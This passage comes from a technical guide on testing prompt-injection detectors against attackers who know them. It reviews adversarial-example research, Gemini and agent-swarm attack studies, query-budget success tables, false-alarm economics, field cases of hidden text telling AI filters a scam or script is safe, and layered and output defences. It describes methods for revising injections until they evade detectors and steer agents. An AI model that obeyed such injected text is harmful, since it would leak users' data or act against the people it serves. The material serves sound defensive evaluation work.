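An agent can also ignore an injected sentence and use the rest of an email, whereas a detector usually blocks the whole text. Help Net Security reports that under one attack on Qwen3-4B, the agent protected by PromptGuard finished only 16.19% of user tasks, compared with 58.10% for the agent trained with PIPETTE. PromptGuard blocked slightly more of the attacks, but it also discarded data that the agent needed. An attacker who only wants to stop the assistant from working could plant text that the detector is certain to flag, and higher recall would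 make this attack more effective.

### A fresh attack on the final detector

Testing whether training has hardened a detector requires a new attack on the finished version. In DataSentinel's procedure, each round ends with an update to the detector, so training never includes an attack on the final parameters. The same is true of a detector trained on stored attacks. A high detection rate on attacks from training, or on new ones made against an earlier version, shows only that the detector catches attacks that weren't designed against its final version.

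The fresh attack must also go beyond the one used in training. Liu, Jia and colleagues attacked their finished detector, but the attacks that later defeated it took other forms. Testing only changes to the separator doesn't show what happens when the whole instruction changes. The developer should therefore fix the parameters and the threshold, then let the attacker use any wording and any search method that their access allows. Training the detector on the successful attacks afterwards produces a new detector, which must be tested with another fresh attack.

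## How to test a detector against an attacker who knows it

The methods for attacking a finished detector come from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered, often invisibly, so that a neural network misclassifies them. When researchers couldn't make networks classify these images correctly, some tried to detect and reject them instead, much as a prompt-injection detector rejects an email.

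### Ten detectors of altered images

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examines ten detectors of adversarial examples and considers three attackers. The first doesn't know that a detector exists. The second knows everything about it, including its parameters. The third knows the design and training method but not the parameters, so they train a copy on other data and attack the copy, hoping the attack also works on the original.

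One detector was a second neural network trained to separate natural images from altered ones, so it is the closest parallel to a fine-tuned encoder. It caught 98% of the altered handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the original network and the detector into a single function and attacked that. Every attack succeeded, and the images needed only about 10% more alteration than without the detector. Designs that added a neural network as the detector were the least effective of all those tested.

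Another detector was harder to defeat. It ran the network many times, with random parts switched off each time, and flagged an image if the runs disagreed. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the same kind of combined function, and it still caught 60% of the altered images. The detector would have seemed fairly robust if they had stopped there, but they looked for why the attack often failed. The measure of disagreement used the network's probabilities, which vary by several orders of magnitude, so no fixed weight could balance it against the attack's other aims. They then wrote a loss that required the image to fool many randomly reduced versions of the network at once, and 98% of the attacks succeeded.

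This detector forced the attacker to change the images more, about five times as much on a set of small colour photographs, but people still could not see the changes. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken.

### Rules from later failures

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports a common cause of such misleading results. The researchers studied nine defences from one conference whose developers claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which are missing, wrong or too noisy to lead an attacker to a successful image. The researchers defeated six of these seven defences completely and one partly.

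They described three causes and a way around each:

- A defence may include a step without a useful gradient, such as a program that cleans up the image. The attacker runs the real step but uses a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient. If the step changes most images very little, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the step did nothing.
- A defence may act at random. The attacker then averages the gradient over many random draws.
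- A defence may repeat a computation so often that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The attacker can restate the problem in other variables to avoid this.

Text detectors have similar parts. A program that replaces look-alike letters leaves most emails unchanged, so a tester can ignore it when computing gradients, then run it when checking the result. A tester can train a smooth network to imitate a random forest or MTK's neighbour ranks, or search for attacks using only their scores.

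By 2020, nearly all developers of image defences were testing them with adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen of the recent defences they chose, using well-known techniques. Developers had often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues recommend finding the one or two components that a complicated defence depends on, and keeping the attack simple enough that the tester can see why if the attack fails.

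They also warn about inconsistent losses, where a better loss value doesn't mean a stronger attack, so even a perfect search may fail. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in Google's attacks on its own Gemini models. One score was based on the average probability that the model gave to each token of the tool call the attacker wanted. An injection could score well because the later tokens were easy to predict, even if the model was very unlikely to begin the call.

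Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences they studied. Language models can now do part of this work, as in the search by Nasr and colleagues. Someone still has to check whether the automated attack has targeted the weaknesses specific to the detector.

### What the attacks are adapted to

Researchers sometimes describe attacks as adaptive when nobody has adapted them to the detector. It helps to separate three grades of test:

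| Attacks in the test | What the attacker learns from a failure | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing | Recall on known attacks |
| Adapted to the language model | Whether the model obeyed | Recall on injections that are more likely to work |
| Adapted to the detector | Also whether the detector flagged the text, or its score | How hard the detector is to evade |

In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey ran a test of the middle grade in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* They compared five methods for detecting injections from a language model's internal signals, using 2,000 attacks on each of two models. They replaced some failed attacks with rewritten versions that worked, 53 for a Qwen model and 234 for a Gemma model. The attacker rewrote these using only the language model's behaviour and never saw a detector's score.

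Their results show why a test should separate injections that work from those that don't. Two of the methods they tested were PIShield, the linear classifier on activations, and Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction. On the Qwen model, the two had almost the same AUC, at 0.793 and 0.794. But for attacks that the model obeyed, PIShield had an AUC of 0.637 and Attention Tracker had 0.949. For attacks that the model did not obey, PIShield had 0.898 and Attention Tracker had 0.691. An operator who mainly wants to stop successful attacks would choose Attention Tracker, but could not tell this from the overall AUCs.

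These results don't show that Attention Tracker would withstand an attacker who knows it. An attacker who could see its score might look for injections that the model follows while its attention stays on the user's instruction. Rewritten attacks also made up at most 7% of successful attacks on Qwen, compared with up to 41% on Gemma, so the Qwen results mostly describe fixed attacks.

### Fixing the detector and describing the attacker

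Before testing at the highest grade, the tester fixes the detector's parameters, its threshold and any program that cleans the text before the detector reads it. The threshold should be set using benign texts reserved for this purpose, so that the false-positive rate is known before the attack begins. Otherwise, a developer could lower the threshold until the attack fails and still report the false-positive rate from the old threshold. The language model and its instructions must also stay the same, because end-to-end success depends on them.

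The tester then writes down what the attacker knows, what feedback the attacker gets from each attempt and how many attempts the attacker can make. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the attacker should know at least the detector's design.

A tester can work efficiently through Carlini and Wagner's three attackers by starting with attacks made without knowledge of the detector. If these get through, the detector has failed. Otherwise, the tester gives the attacker full access. If the best attack with full access fails, there is no need to test attackers with less access, because they can't do better. If it succeeds, the tester can train a copy of the detector on other data and check whether attacks on the copy also work on the original.

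In practice, nobody knows the best attack, so a tester should try several families. Google used three main attacks on Gemini. Beam Search adds random tokens to an injection and keeps those that make the model more likely to obey. Actor-Critic and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) use language models to write injections in ordinary sentences. Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections, then used all three to try to steal a passport number through a calendar invitation. The table gives the end-to-end success rate of the best injection from each attack:

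| Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |
| Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| TAP | 100% | 94.6% |

A tester who had tried only Beam Search would have concluded that the training had solved the problem.

Human testers can think of attacks that a program doesn't find. Shi and colleagues found their first successful injections against Gemini by hand, but couldn't write enough of them to keep up with new versions of the model. A test can use people to find new kinds of attack and programs to try many versions of each.

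### Counting complete attacks

An attack counts as successful only if it gets past the detector and the model follows the injected instructions. After a failed attempt, the attacker can decide what to change based on whether the detector flagged it or the model ignored it.

Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, built a search around this distinction for a public testing platform that they released in April 2026. A language model first rewrites the injection in ten different ways, for example as an author's note or a system update, and tries several versions of each. If none works, it takes one version of each kind and revises it according to what happened:

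- If the defence detected or removed the injection, the language model makes it less conspicuous.
- If the assistant ignored the injection, the language model makes it more commanding.
- If the cause is unclear, the language model examines the assistant's reply, guesses why the attack failed and rewrites the injection accordingly.

This requires only black-box access. The first two revisions can work against each other, so the search may alternate between them until one version achieves both aims.

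Geng and colleagues report that the search got past many defences. A stronger attacker could do better, because they used a small, four-billion-parameter language model to write the attacks, and the program keeps each revision even if it is worse than the last. A detector that withstands this search has passed a useful first test, but it still needs a test designed for its particular weaknesses.

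The tester also needs a strict definition of success. In the Gemini tests, an attack counted as a success only if the model called the right tool with the user's private data. Shi and colleagues optimised each injection on one set of invented conversations and measured its success on 500 others. The attacker therefore couldn't succeed by fitting an injection to a single user, which matters when one email goes to thousands of people.

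### Results at different query budgets

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. It is better to report a curve of S(q), the share of cases in which at least one of the first q attempts succeeds end to end.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, provide two points on this curve for seven web-browsing agents. Their benchmark consists mostly of injections found on real websites. Their attack program, BrowseSafe-Adapt, tries the original injection first. If it fails, one language model works out why and another revises the injection, for up to 64 attempts per task. The results for 1,024 tasks were:

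| Agent's language model | Success on first attempt | Success within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

On the first attempt, GPT-5.5 looks safer than Claude Sonnet 5, but after 64 attempts, attackers have succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.5 as against Claude Sonnet 5. Kimi K2 is among the safest on the first attempt and the least safe after 64. First-attempt results alone would therefore mislead a buyer comparing these models. The attacks adapted to the agents, not to a separate detector, but a ranking of detectors could also change with the number of attempts allowed.

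Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, used larger budgets in a Google DeepMind study from November 2026. Sixteen AI agents worked in eight teams, shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. Each agent could make 20 attempts, so the maximum was 320 per scenario. In each of 100 scenarios, the attackers tried to make a model call a tool that had nothing to do with the user's request. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the models resisted in these shares of scenarios:

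| Model under attack | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |

A simple calculation helps to interpret the first row. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then

S(q) = 1 − (1 − p)^q

A model that resisted 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios would then resist 320 attempts in 0.87^(320/150), or about 74%, of them. The measured rate was 66%. With only 100 scenarios, the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that attempts became less effective after the first 150. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same calculation gives 10%, which matches the measurement.

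The attacker's ability matters as much as the number of attempts. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in every scenario when Gemini 3.8 Flash or an older Flash model ran the attack, so a tester using either attacker would have reported perfect resistance.

Attackers can also learn from one scenario to the next. With Argon attacking, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 150 attempts in 35% of scenarios when the attacker started with no list of strategies and couldn't build one. This fell to 5% when the attacker could save successful strategies and reuse them in later scenarios. A test that resets the attacker after every scenario can greatly underestimate someone who attacks the same system for weeks.

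Kurakin and colleagues turned off the Gemini models' external defences for these tests, so the results are for the models alone. To test a detector, one would run the same attacker with and without the detector and plot both curves.

### Checking that the attack was strong enough

Shi and colleagues' tests of Gemini 2.0 show how a weak attack can make a defence look strong. They first optimised injections against the model without any defence and then tried them on the defended system. Next, they optimised new injections with each defence in place. Four of the eight defences were classifiers, though none was based on embeddings. The table gives the end-to-end success rate of the best injection of each kind:

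| What the classifier checks | Optimised without the defence | Optimised against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| How predictable the outside text is (perplexity) | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| The outside text and possibly the model's response, judged by the same model | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| The outside text and the model's response, judged by a separate model | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| The user's request and the model's response, judged by a separate model | 0.4% | 3.0% |

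In the first and third rows, the attack adapted to the defence succeeded less often than the original. An attacker who knows the defence can still use an injection made without it, so the true success rate in the third row is at least 68.2%. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended system guided the search poorly, as obfuscated gradients do. The adapted attack did at least as well as the original in 16 of the 24 combinations of eight defences and three attacks. A tester should therefore also run the original attacks and report the attacker's best result.

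The classifier in the last row doesn't receive the outside text, so the attacker can't give it input directly. This may partly explain why it did best. However, it works only after the model has produced a response.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that obfuscated gradients are protecting an image defence. Most of them have a counterpart for text:

- A short search should not do better than a long one.
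- An attack with full access should do at least as well as an attack that sees only scores or verdicts.
- Random changes should not find successful injections that a guided search misses.
- A larger allowance of changes or attempts should lead to more successes.
- With no limits, the attack should always succeed.

For text, the last check means dropping the requirement that the language model follow the injected instruction. An attacker who only has to get past the detector can send any harmless text, such as a cake recipe, so the evasion rate should be close to 100%. If it isn't, either the attack search is broken or the detector flags almost everything, as the retrained layer 0 probe did in Jahed and Alouani's study.

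Running the attack without a detector is also useful, because it shows whether the attack does better than a plain injection. The optimised injections used against AlignSentinel and those from AutoDojo do no better.

Passing all these checks doesn't prove that the attack was strong. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a conclusive test, although obfuscated gradients don't always produce them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes a longer checklist, with a warning that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

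### False positives and completed tasks

The tester also has to measure how often the detector flags legitimate inputs. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. They note that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never flags natural images, or useless if it flags many of them.

When the detector protects an assistant, the tester should also report how many user tasks the assistant completes with and without an attack. PIArena reports both the attack success rate and how well the assistant does the user's task.

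The benign texts need as much care as the attacks. *BrowseSafe++* pairs each page that has an injection with the same page without it, so a detector can't rely on differences in topic or style. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for injections, it flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages.

BrowseSafe-Guard, a much smaller detector, flagged 1.35% of clean pages in HTML and 7.40% of the same pages after conversion to Markdown. An operator should therefore test a detector on text in the form that the assistant will read. BrowseSafe-Guard also had an advantage in the comparison with GPT-6 Astra, because Chen and colleagues trained it on other pages from the same benchmark, which were made in the same way as the test pages.

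### Repeating the test after a change

Google's results show that old attacks may be a poor test of a retrained model. In a set of 1,799 prompts, injections optimised against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model but only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. But when Shi and colleagues attacked Gemini 2.5 directly, TAP's best injection succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario, as reported above. In a similar email scenario, its best injection succeeded 53.6% of the time, down from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0.

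The 18% and the 94.6% are not directly comparable, because the first is an average over many prompts and several tools, while the second is the result of the best injection in a single scenario. Google had also left the calendar tool out of the training data. Even so, Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the new attacks.

Attacks written by people go out of date too. Kurakin and colleagues, citing Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, write that less than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan Arena, a public contest, succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Yet when Kurakin and colleagues attacked Argon with their own swarm, it succeeded in 34% of scenarios. The gap is also partly due to the swarm asking for harmless actions, which meant a model couldn't resist simply by recognising that an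 action was dangerous.

A detector needs a new test after changes such as retraining, a different threshold, new rules for cleaning text or a new language model behind it. A new language model changes which of the texts that pass the detector will work as attacks, though it doesn't change the detector's output for a given text unless the detector is a probe on that model. Google runs its attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. A smaller operator could at least repeat the search for attacks before each release and keep the old attacks as a quick check for mistakes.

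### When nobody has broken a detector

Athalye and colleagues point out an asymmetry between attack and defence. One successful attack shows that an attacker can get past a defence, but a defender has to show that no attack can. In terms of success rates:

best attack tried ≤ best attack possible

A test gives a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve but no upper bound, and statistics can't supply one. If 300 attacks chosen at random from a large pool all fail, the success rate of the whole pool is probably below 1%. But that estimate doesn't cover attacks outside the pool, and an attacker doesn't have to choose at random.

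A proof could set an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve. Some image defences guarantee that no alteration below a certain size will change the result. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), these guarantees typically don't cover even all the alterations that are too small for people to see, and they require a lot of computation. Such a guarantee is even harder to provide for text, because an attacker may use any wording.

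Failed attacks are evidence that a defence works, especially when many capable people have tried to break it for a long time. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences, including adversarial training with attacks generated during training. Its accuracy under their attack was 47%, and they found no reason to reject its developers' claims. Eight years later, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still describes adversarial training as robust in practice. But adversarial training works poorly for large models and reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

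None of the prompt-injection detectors described so far has withstood independent attacks for nearly as long. Developers can make such attacks easier to run by publishing their code. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they tested because the developers had not released the code.

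## What a detector that can be evaded is worth

A detector that fails against a new attack may still be worth running, because many attackers won't bother to adapt to it. Its value depends on how many do, how much harm they cause, how disruptive the false alarms are and what else protects the system.

### Attacks stopped and harm stopped

Take two detectors with the same false-positive rate and invented recall figures. Detector A flags 95% of ordinary injections, but only 10% of those that an attacker has adapted to it. If a share a of all attacks is adaptive, its overall recall is:

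R(a) = (1 − a) · 0.95 + a · 0.10

If a detector catches 95% of non-adaptive attacks and 10% of adaptive ones, and a fifth of attacks are adaptive, it catches 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78 of all attacks. But people who take the trouble to adapt an attack probably want to do more serious harm. If adaptive attacks account for 80% of the potential harm, the detector prevents only 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.27 of it.

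Detector B flags 88% of ordinary injections and 50% of adaptive ones:

| Case | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks stopped, none adaptive | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Share of attacks stopped, a fifth adaptive | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Share of harm stopped, 80% of it from adaptive attacks | 0.27 | 0.58 |

A static test would favour A. If a is the share of attacks that adapt, the two detectors stop equally many attacks when 0.95 − 0.85a = 0.88 − 0.38a, so B stops more once a exceeds about 15%. That threshold can be much lower if we count harm prevented and adaptive attacks do more harm than ordinary ones. For example, if adaptive attacks make up a fifth of all attacks but cause 80% of the harm, each does 16 times as much harm as an ordinary attack. At that ratio, B prevents more harm once about 1% of attacks adapt.

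*Voluntary Servitude* (2026) measured a similar gap on text written in the style of travel reviews. Some of the malicious texts gave the AI agent commands. Others imitated a traveller's safety warning, with no command in them. The table shows how often each kind of text steered the agent without a detector, and how often Protect AI's detector and the commercial detector Lakera Guard flagged it:

| Text | Success without a detector | Protect AI flags | Lakera Guard flags |
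|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 66.0% | 46% | 84% |
| Safety warnings | 60.4% | 0% | 22% |
| Genuine reviews | not applicable | 0% | 8% |

With Lakera Guard in place, the estimated success rate is 10.6% for commands and 47.1% for safety warnings. The paper multiplies the share of texts that pass by the success rate without a detector, which gives only an estimate because the warnings that pass may steer the agent more or less often than the others. Lakera Guard caught more of both kinds than Protect AI's detector, but it also flagged one genuine review in twelve, so recall alone doesn't show which is better.

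### The cost of false alarms

Suppose one text in 10,000 contains an injection and detector A has a false-positive rate of 1%. Among 10,000 texts, it raises about 100 false alarms and at most one real alarm, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

Whether the detector is worth its false alarms depends on the stakes. Let H be the average harm that an injection does when nothing stops it, c the cost of blocking one benign text, and r the share of harm that the detector prevents. Per 10,000 texts, the detector pays for itself if:

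r · H > 100 · c

With r = 0.95, as a static test might suggest, the detector is worth using only if an injection does more than about 105 times as much harm as a false alarm. With r = 0.27, the threshold rises to about 370 times. A stolen payment may well outweigh 370 blocked newsletters, but an injection that only adds a stray line about tomatoes doesn't. The harm from a false alarm, c, isn't always small either, because an agent that loses data it needs can fail at the user's task, as often happened when PromptGuard filtered the agent's input in the PIPETTE tests. The 1% false-alarm rate is also optimistic for anyone who receives a lot of mail about computer security, given the over-defence that Shire and Kim found.

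Injections on the open web are even rarer than in this example. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. At that rate, a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 1,300 false alarms for every injection it caught. The true rate must be higher, because the search could find only injections that used the listed phrases. A system that an attacker has chosen to target may also encounter injections far more often than they appear on random web pages.

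The search shows how hard it is to detect rare events. It flagged a page on which the researchers then confirmed no injection only about once in every 112,000 pages, yet these false alarms made up more than half of the 20,350 pages it flagged. In a similar scan that Google described in April 2026, most of the pages matching well-known phrases were research papers, teaching material and articles about prompt injection.

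### How attackers in the field adapt

The share of attacks that adapt to a detector matters most in these calculations, but the field reports don't measure it. They do show that some attackers now write text specifically for AI filters.

Sublime Security, a company that filters email, has published the most direct evidence. In *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* (May 2026), Bertiger and Wescott wrote that the most common injections they see try to make a filter classify a scam as harmless. The scammer hides a long passage from a genuine newsletter or a novel in the email, using tiny or nearly invisible type. The recipient sees only the scam, but the filter also processes the passage. The passage contains no instruction, so it isn't strictly a prompt injection and is closer to the text that attackers add to move an embedding.

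Sublime's filter caught both emails that Bertiger and Wescott describe. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen "a few dozen" unique cases in one week and none that worked. In June, Scholten and Filar (2026) reported in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections Sublime sees are attempts to get a benign verdict. They also described a more elaborate phishing campaign, which the filter caught. Its emails contained text that imitated browser data and an AI system's own commentary. But Sublime sells the filter, and the company can't count the emails its filter missed unless someone finds them later. These reports are therefore better evidence that attackers are trying to evade AI filters than that the attempts are failing.

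Other companies have seen similar attempts. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake invoice email from September 2025 with hidden text instructing a language model to classify it as benign. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, has reported its first case of an injection used to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

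Cloudflare (2026) tested whether such text works. In March 2026, its analysts found scripts on its network that contained thousands of lines of notices, in several languages, telling an AI auditor that the code was safe. They added similar notices to 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive, and had seven language models judge them in 18,400 calls. Without the notices, the models caught 67.3% of the scripts on average. This fell to 53.3% when the notices made up less than 1% of the file, but rose to 99% when they made up more than 25%, because so many claims of safety looked suspicious. The attackers whose scripts prompted the study therefore probably used far too much text to fool the models.

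Some of the drop to 53.3% may be due to file size, since a given number of notices makes up less than 1% of a file only if the file is large. With or without notices, the models caught 12–18% of scripts in files over 3 MB, where a few malicious lines sat among a lot of ordinary library code. Another reason for caution is that, in a study by Thornton cited in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), planted comments claiming that someone had already audited the code did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

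The attackers in these reports knew or guessed that an AI system would read their text. Nothing indicates that they had tested the text against the filter, as an adaptive attacker would. A detector's recall on such attacks could be anywhere between the 10% and the 95% in the example.

Injections on web pages show even less adaptation. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they confirmed. Many were not attacks in the usual sense, since site operators had put about four-fifths of those found in the main web archive on their own pages, sometimes to keep AI crawlers away or identify them. Google saw little sign that attackers were using the advanced data-theft techniques researchers had published in 2025. However, both searches began with known phrases, so they would have missed an attacker who avoided those phrases.

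The share of adaptive attacks may also rise. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of malicious injections in Google's scans grew by 32%, and Google expects more sophisticated ones as AI agents make attacks cheaper. The swarm of AI agents that Kurakin and colleagues built already adapts attacks without a human expert. An operator who chooses detector A because few attackers adapt today may have to reconsider while the detector is still in use.

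### Making failed attempts costly

A detector can also be useful if failed attempts have consequences. Suppose that each attempt has a 5% chance of success, independent of the others, and that the detector flags every failure. (These numbers are also invented.) If failures have no consequences, an attacker with 50 attempts has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. If the operator blocks the sender after three flags, the attacker must succeed within the first three attempts, and the chance falls to 14% (1 − 0.95³).

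This protection depends on the detector flagging the failures. An attempt can also fail quietly, when the text passes the detector but the assistant ignores it. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and f the chance that the detector flags it. Quiet failures don't count towards the limit, so a patient attacker succeeds before the third flag with a probability of:

1 − (f / (p + f))³

With p = 5% and f = 95%, this is 14%, as before. If f is instead 10%, which is detector A's recall on adaptive attacks, the result rises to 70%. A lockout therefore protects least against the attackers who are best at evading the detector.

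It can also lock out innocent people. At a false-positive rate of 1%, someone who sends 200 harmless emails a year has a 32% chance of being flagged at least three times that year. An operator can let flags expire after a few weeks, but this also gives more attempts to an attacker who is willing to wait.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a milder measure in prompt-shield, an open-source detection system. When a source often sends texts that score just below the threshold, the system lowers the threshold for that source. In a test with a threshold of 0.7, the system passed ten texts scoring 0.65 from one source, then blocked an eleventh scoring 0.63. A 0.63 text from another source still passed, so an attacker could escape the stricter threshold by using a new email address.

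An attacker who rehearses on a downloaded copy doesn't need to change addresses, because the victim's operator never sees the failures. Suppose each text that worked in rehearsal has a 60% chance of working on the real system. That figure is slightly below the lowest transfer rate that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured between assistants, although they used no detector. If the chances were independent, at least one of three texts would work with a probability of 94%. A lockout is more useful when the deployed detector differs from any public copy, because rehearsal is then a less reliable guide to what will work.

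Real attempts aren't independent, however. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, which come from tests with an adaptive attacker:

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
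| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The measured rate grows more slowly because almost nothing the attacker tries works on some targets. Suppose that half of all targets are immune and that each attempt on the others has a 10% chance of success. The first attempt still succeeds 5% of the time on average, and three attempts still succeed against 14% of targets, but 50 attempts succeed against about 50% instead of 92%. The simple calculation can therefore greatly overstate how much a lockout achieves.

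Learning has the opposite effect, since an attacker who learns from failures has a better chance on later attempts. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) used an adaptive program to extract secrets from a chatbot's instructions, with ten attempts per round. Against most defences, the program obtained little or nothing for dozens or hundreds of rounds, then got nearly everything in one round. A lockout that ended the search early would have prevented these breakthroughs, unless the attacker could continue elsewhere.

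### Whether more layers help

Operators often add more detectors to catch injections that the first one misses. This can work very well against fixed attacks. If two detectors each miss 30% of injections and their misses are independent, both miss only 9%, while the combined false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 2%. But if both miss the same 30%, the second detector adds only false alarms.

Munirathinam argues that detectors should rely on signals as different as possible, because an attacker then has to evade all of them with the same text. He proposes seven techniques from other fields and has built four of them into prompt-shield, alongside phrase rules and a fine-tuned classifier. One compares a text with known attacks the way biologists align protein sequences, allowing for synonyms and inserted words. Another looks for a change in writing style within a document, as scholars do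 when they suspect a second author.

Both of these detectors failed against targeted attacks when used alone. The alignment detector caught 19 of 20 ordinary attacks, but none after Munirathinam replaced key words with synonyms missing from its tables. The style detector caught 20 of 20 when the injection sat inside a long document, but none when he removed the surrounding text, because it ignores anything under 100 tokens. The complete system flagged all 20 of these short texts, and still flagged 14 with the fine-tuned classifier switched off.

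This is evidence that layers help against an attacker who knows only one of them. It provides little evidence about an attacker who knows the whole system, because Munirathinam wrote the 20 texts to evade only the style detector, not the classifier that flagged them all. He acknowledges that a full test must target each layer and plans to run one.

His test on 50 generated business documents also shows that a layer can add false alarms without adding protection. With the fine-tuned classifier off, the system caught 22 of 30 injections written in the same tone as their documents and flagged 2 of 20 clean documents. The style detector alone caught none of the injections and also flagged two clean documents, so it may have contributed only the false alarms.

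Deep and colleagues found evidence for both sides of the dispute. Their input screen had two layers, phrase rules followed by a language model used as a classifier. In the long test, it failed in round 39, before any of the other defences. Simply telling the chatbot never to reveal its secrets worked until round 49. But when they combined the screen with four defences built into the prompt, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything. The worst leak scored 0.1 on a scale where revealing a single secret scores 0.3. Each of the five defences had failed on its own, but together they kept the secrets from appearing word for word. The attacker hadn't seen the defences' design, so this result too may overstate how well they would hold up against an informed attacker.

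Layered detectors seem to help most when evading one makes another harder to evade, and they help little when a single change evades them all, as Jahed and Alouani showed with one suffix that got past five probes. Ordinary wording can also get past multiple text classifiers. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Protect AI's detector flagged none of the false safety warnings, so adding it to Lakera Guard would have caught no more of them. Nasr and colleagues also found ordinary-looking texts that got past each of the four detectors they attacked. No combination of detectors that read only the text can distinguish the manager's request for delivery dates from the stranger's identical one.

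### Checking the output

An operator can also use checks that limit what an attack achieves without having to recognise it. The simplest is a program that searches the assistant's reply for secrets before anyone sees it. The program looks for an exact string of characters, so a prompt that gets the language model to reveal a password doesn't change what the program searches for.

In tests by Deep and colleagues, the output filter was the only single defence that never leaked. They report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, either with the filter alone or with every defence combined. They also describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000, so the 15,000 may be the count for each setup. Swept AI, the company behind most of the study, sells security testing.

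The result is less impressive than it looks, because the filter and the scoring program use nearly the same method. The filter blocks a reply that contains pieces of the chatbot's instructions, and the scoring program counts a leak when a reply contains a secret, the chatbot's name or a long phrase from those instructions. The filter would therefore already have blocked almost any leak that the scoring program could detect. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both would miss a secret that was encoded or reworded. An attacker who knew about the filter would ask for the secret in one of those forms, so the test doesn't show how often such an attacker would obtain it.

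They also saw attackers learn about secrets from changes in how the chatbot refused, which an output filter can't detect. The filter is useful for a short list of known strings, such as passwords, but nobody can list in advance every private fact in a user's inbox. The filter also doesn't stop the assistant from making a payment. Deep and colleagues recommend keeping passwords out of the model's instructions where possible, so attackers can't extract them.

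### Limiting the assistant's actions

An action-level policy controls which tools an assistant may use and with what data. If the nursery employee asks only for a summary of her messages, the policy can let the assistant read email but not send it. The stranger's request may still cause the language model to attempt to send the delivery dates, but the policy will block the email.

CaMeL, one of the systems that Narisetty and colleagues compare, keeps outside text from influencing the plan it makes for the user's request. It labels each piece of data with its origin and who may read it, and a program checks these labels before every tool call. According to its developers, it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection attack of the kinds it covers succeeded. It used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

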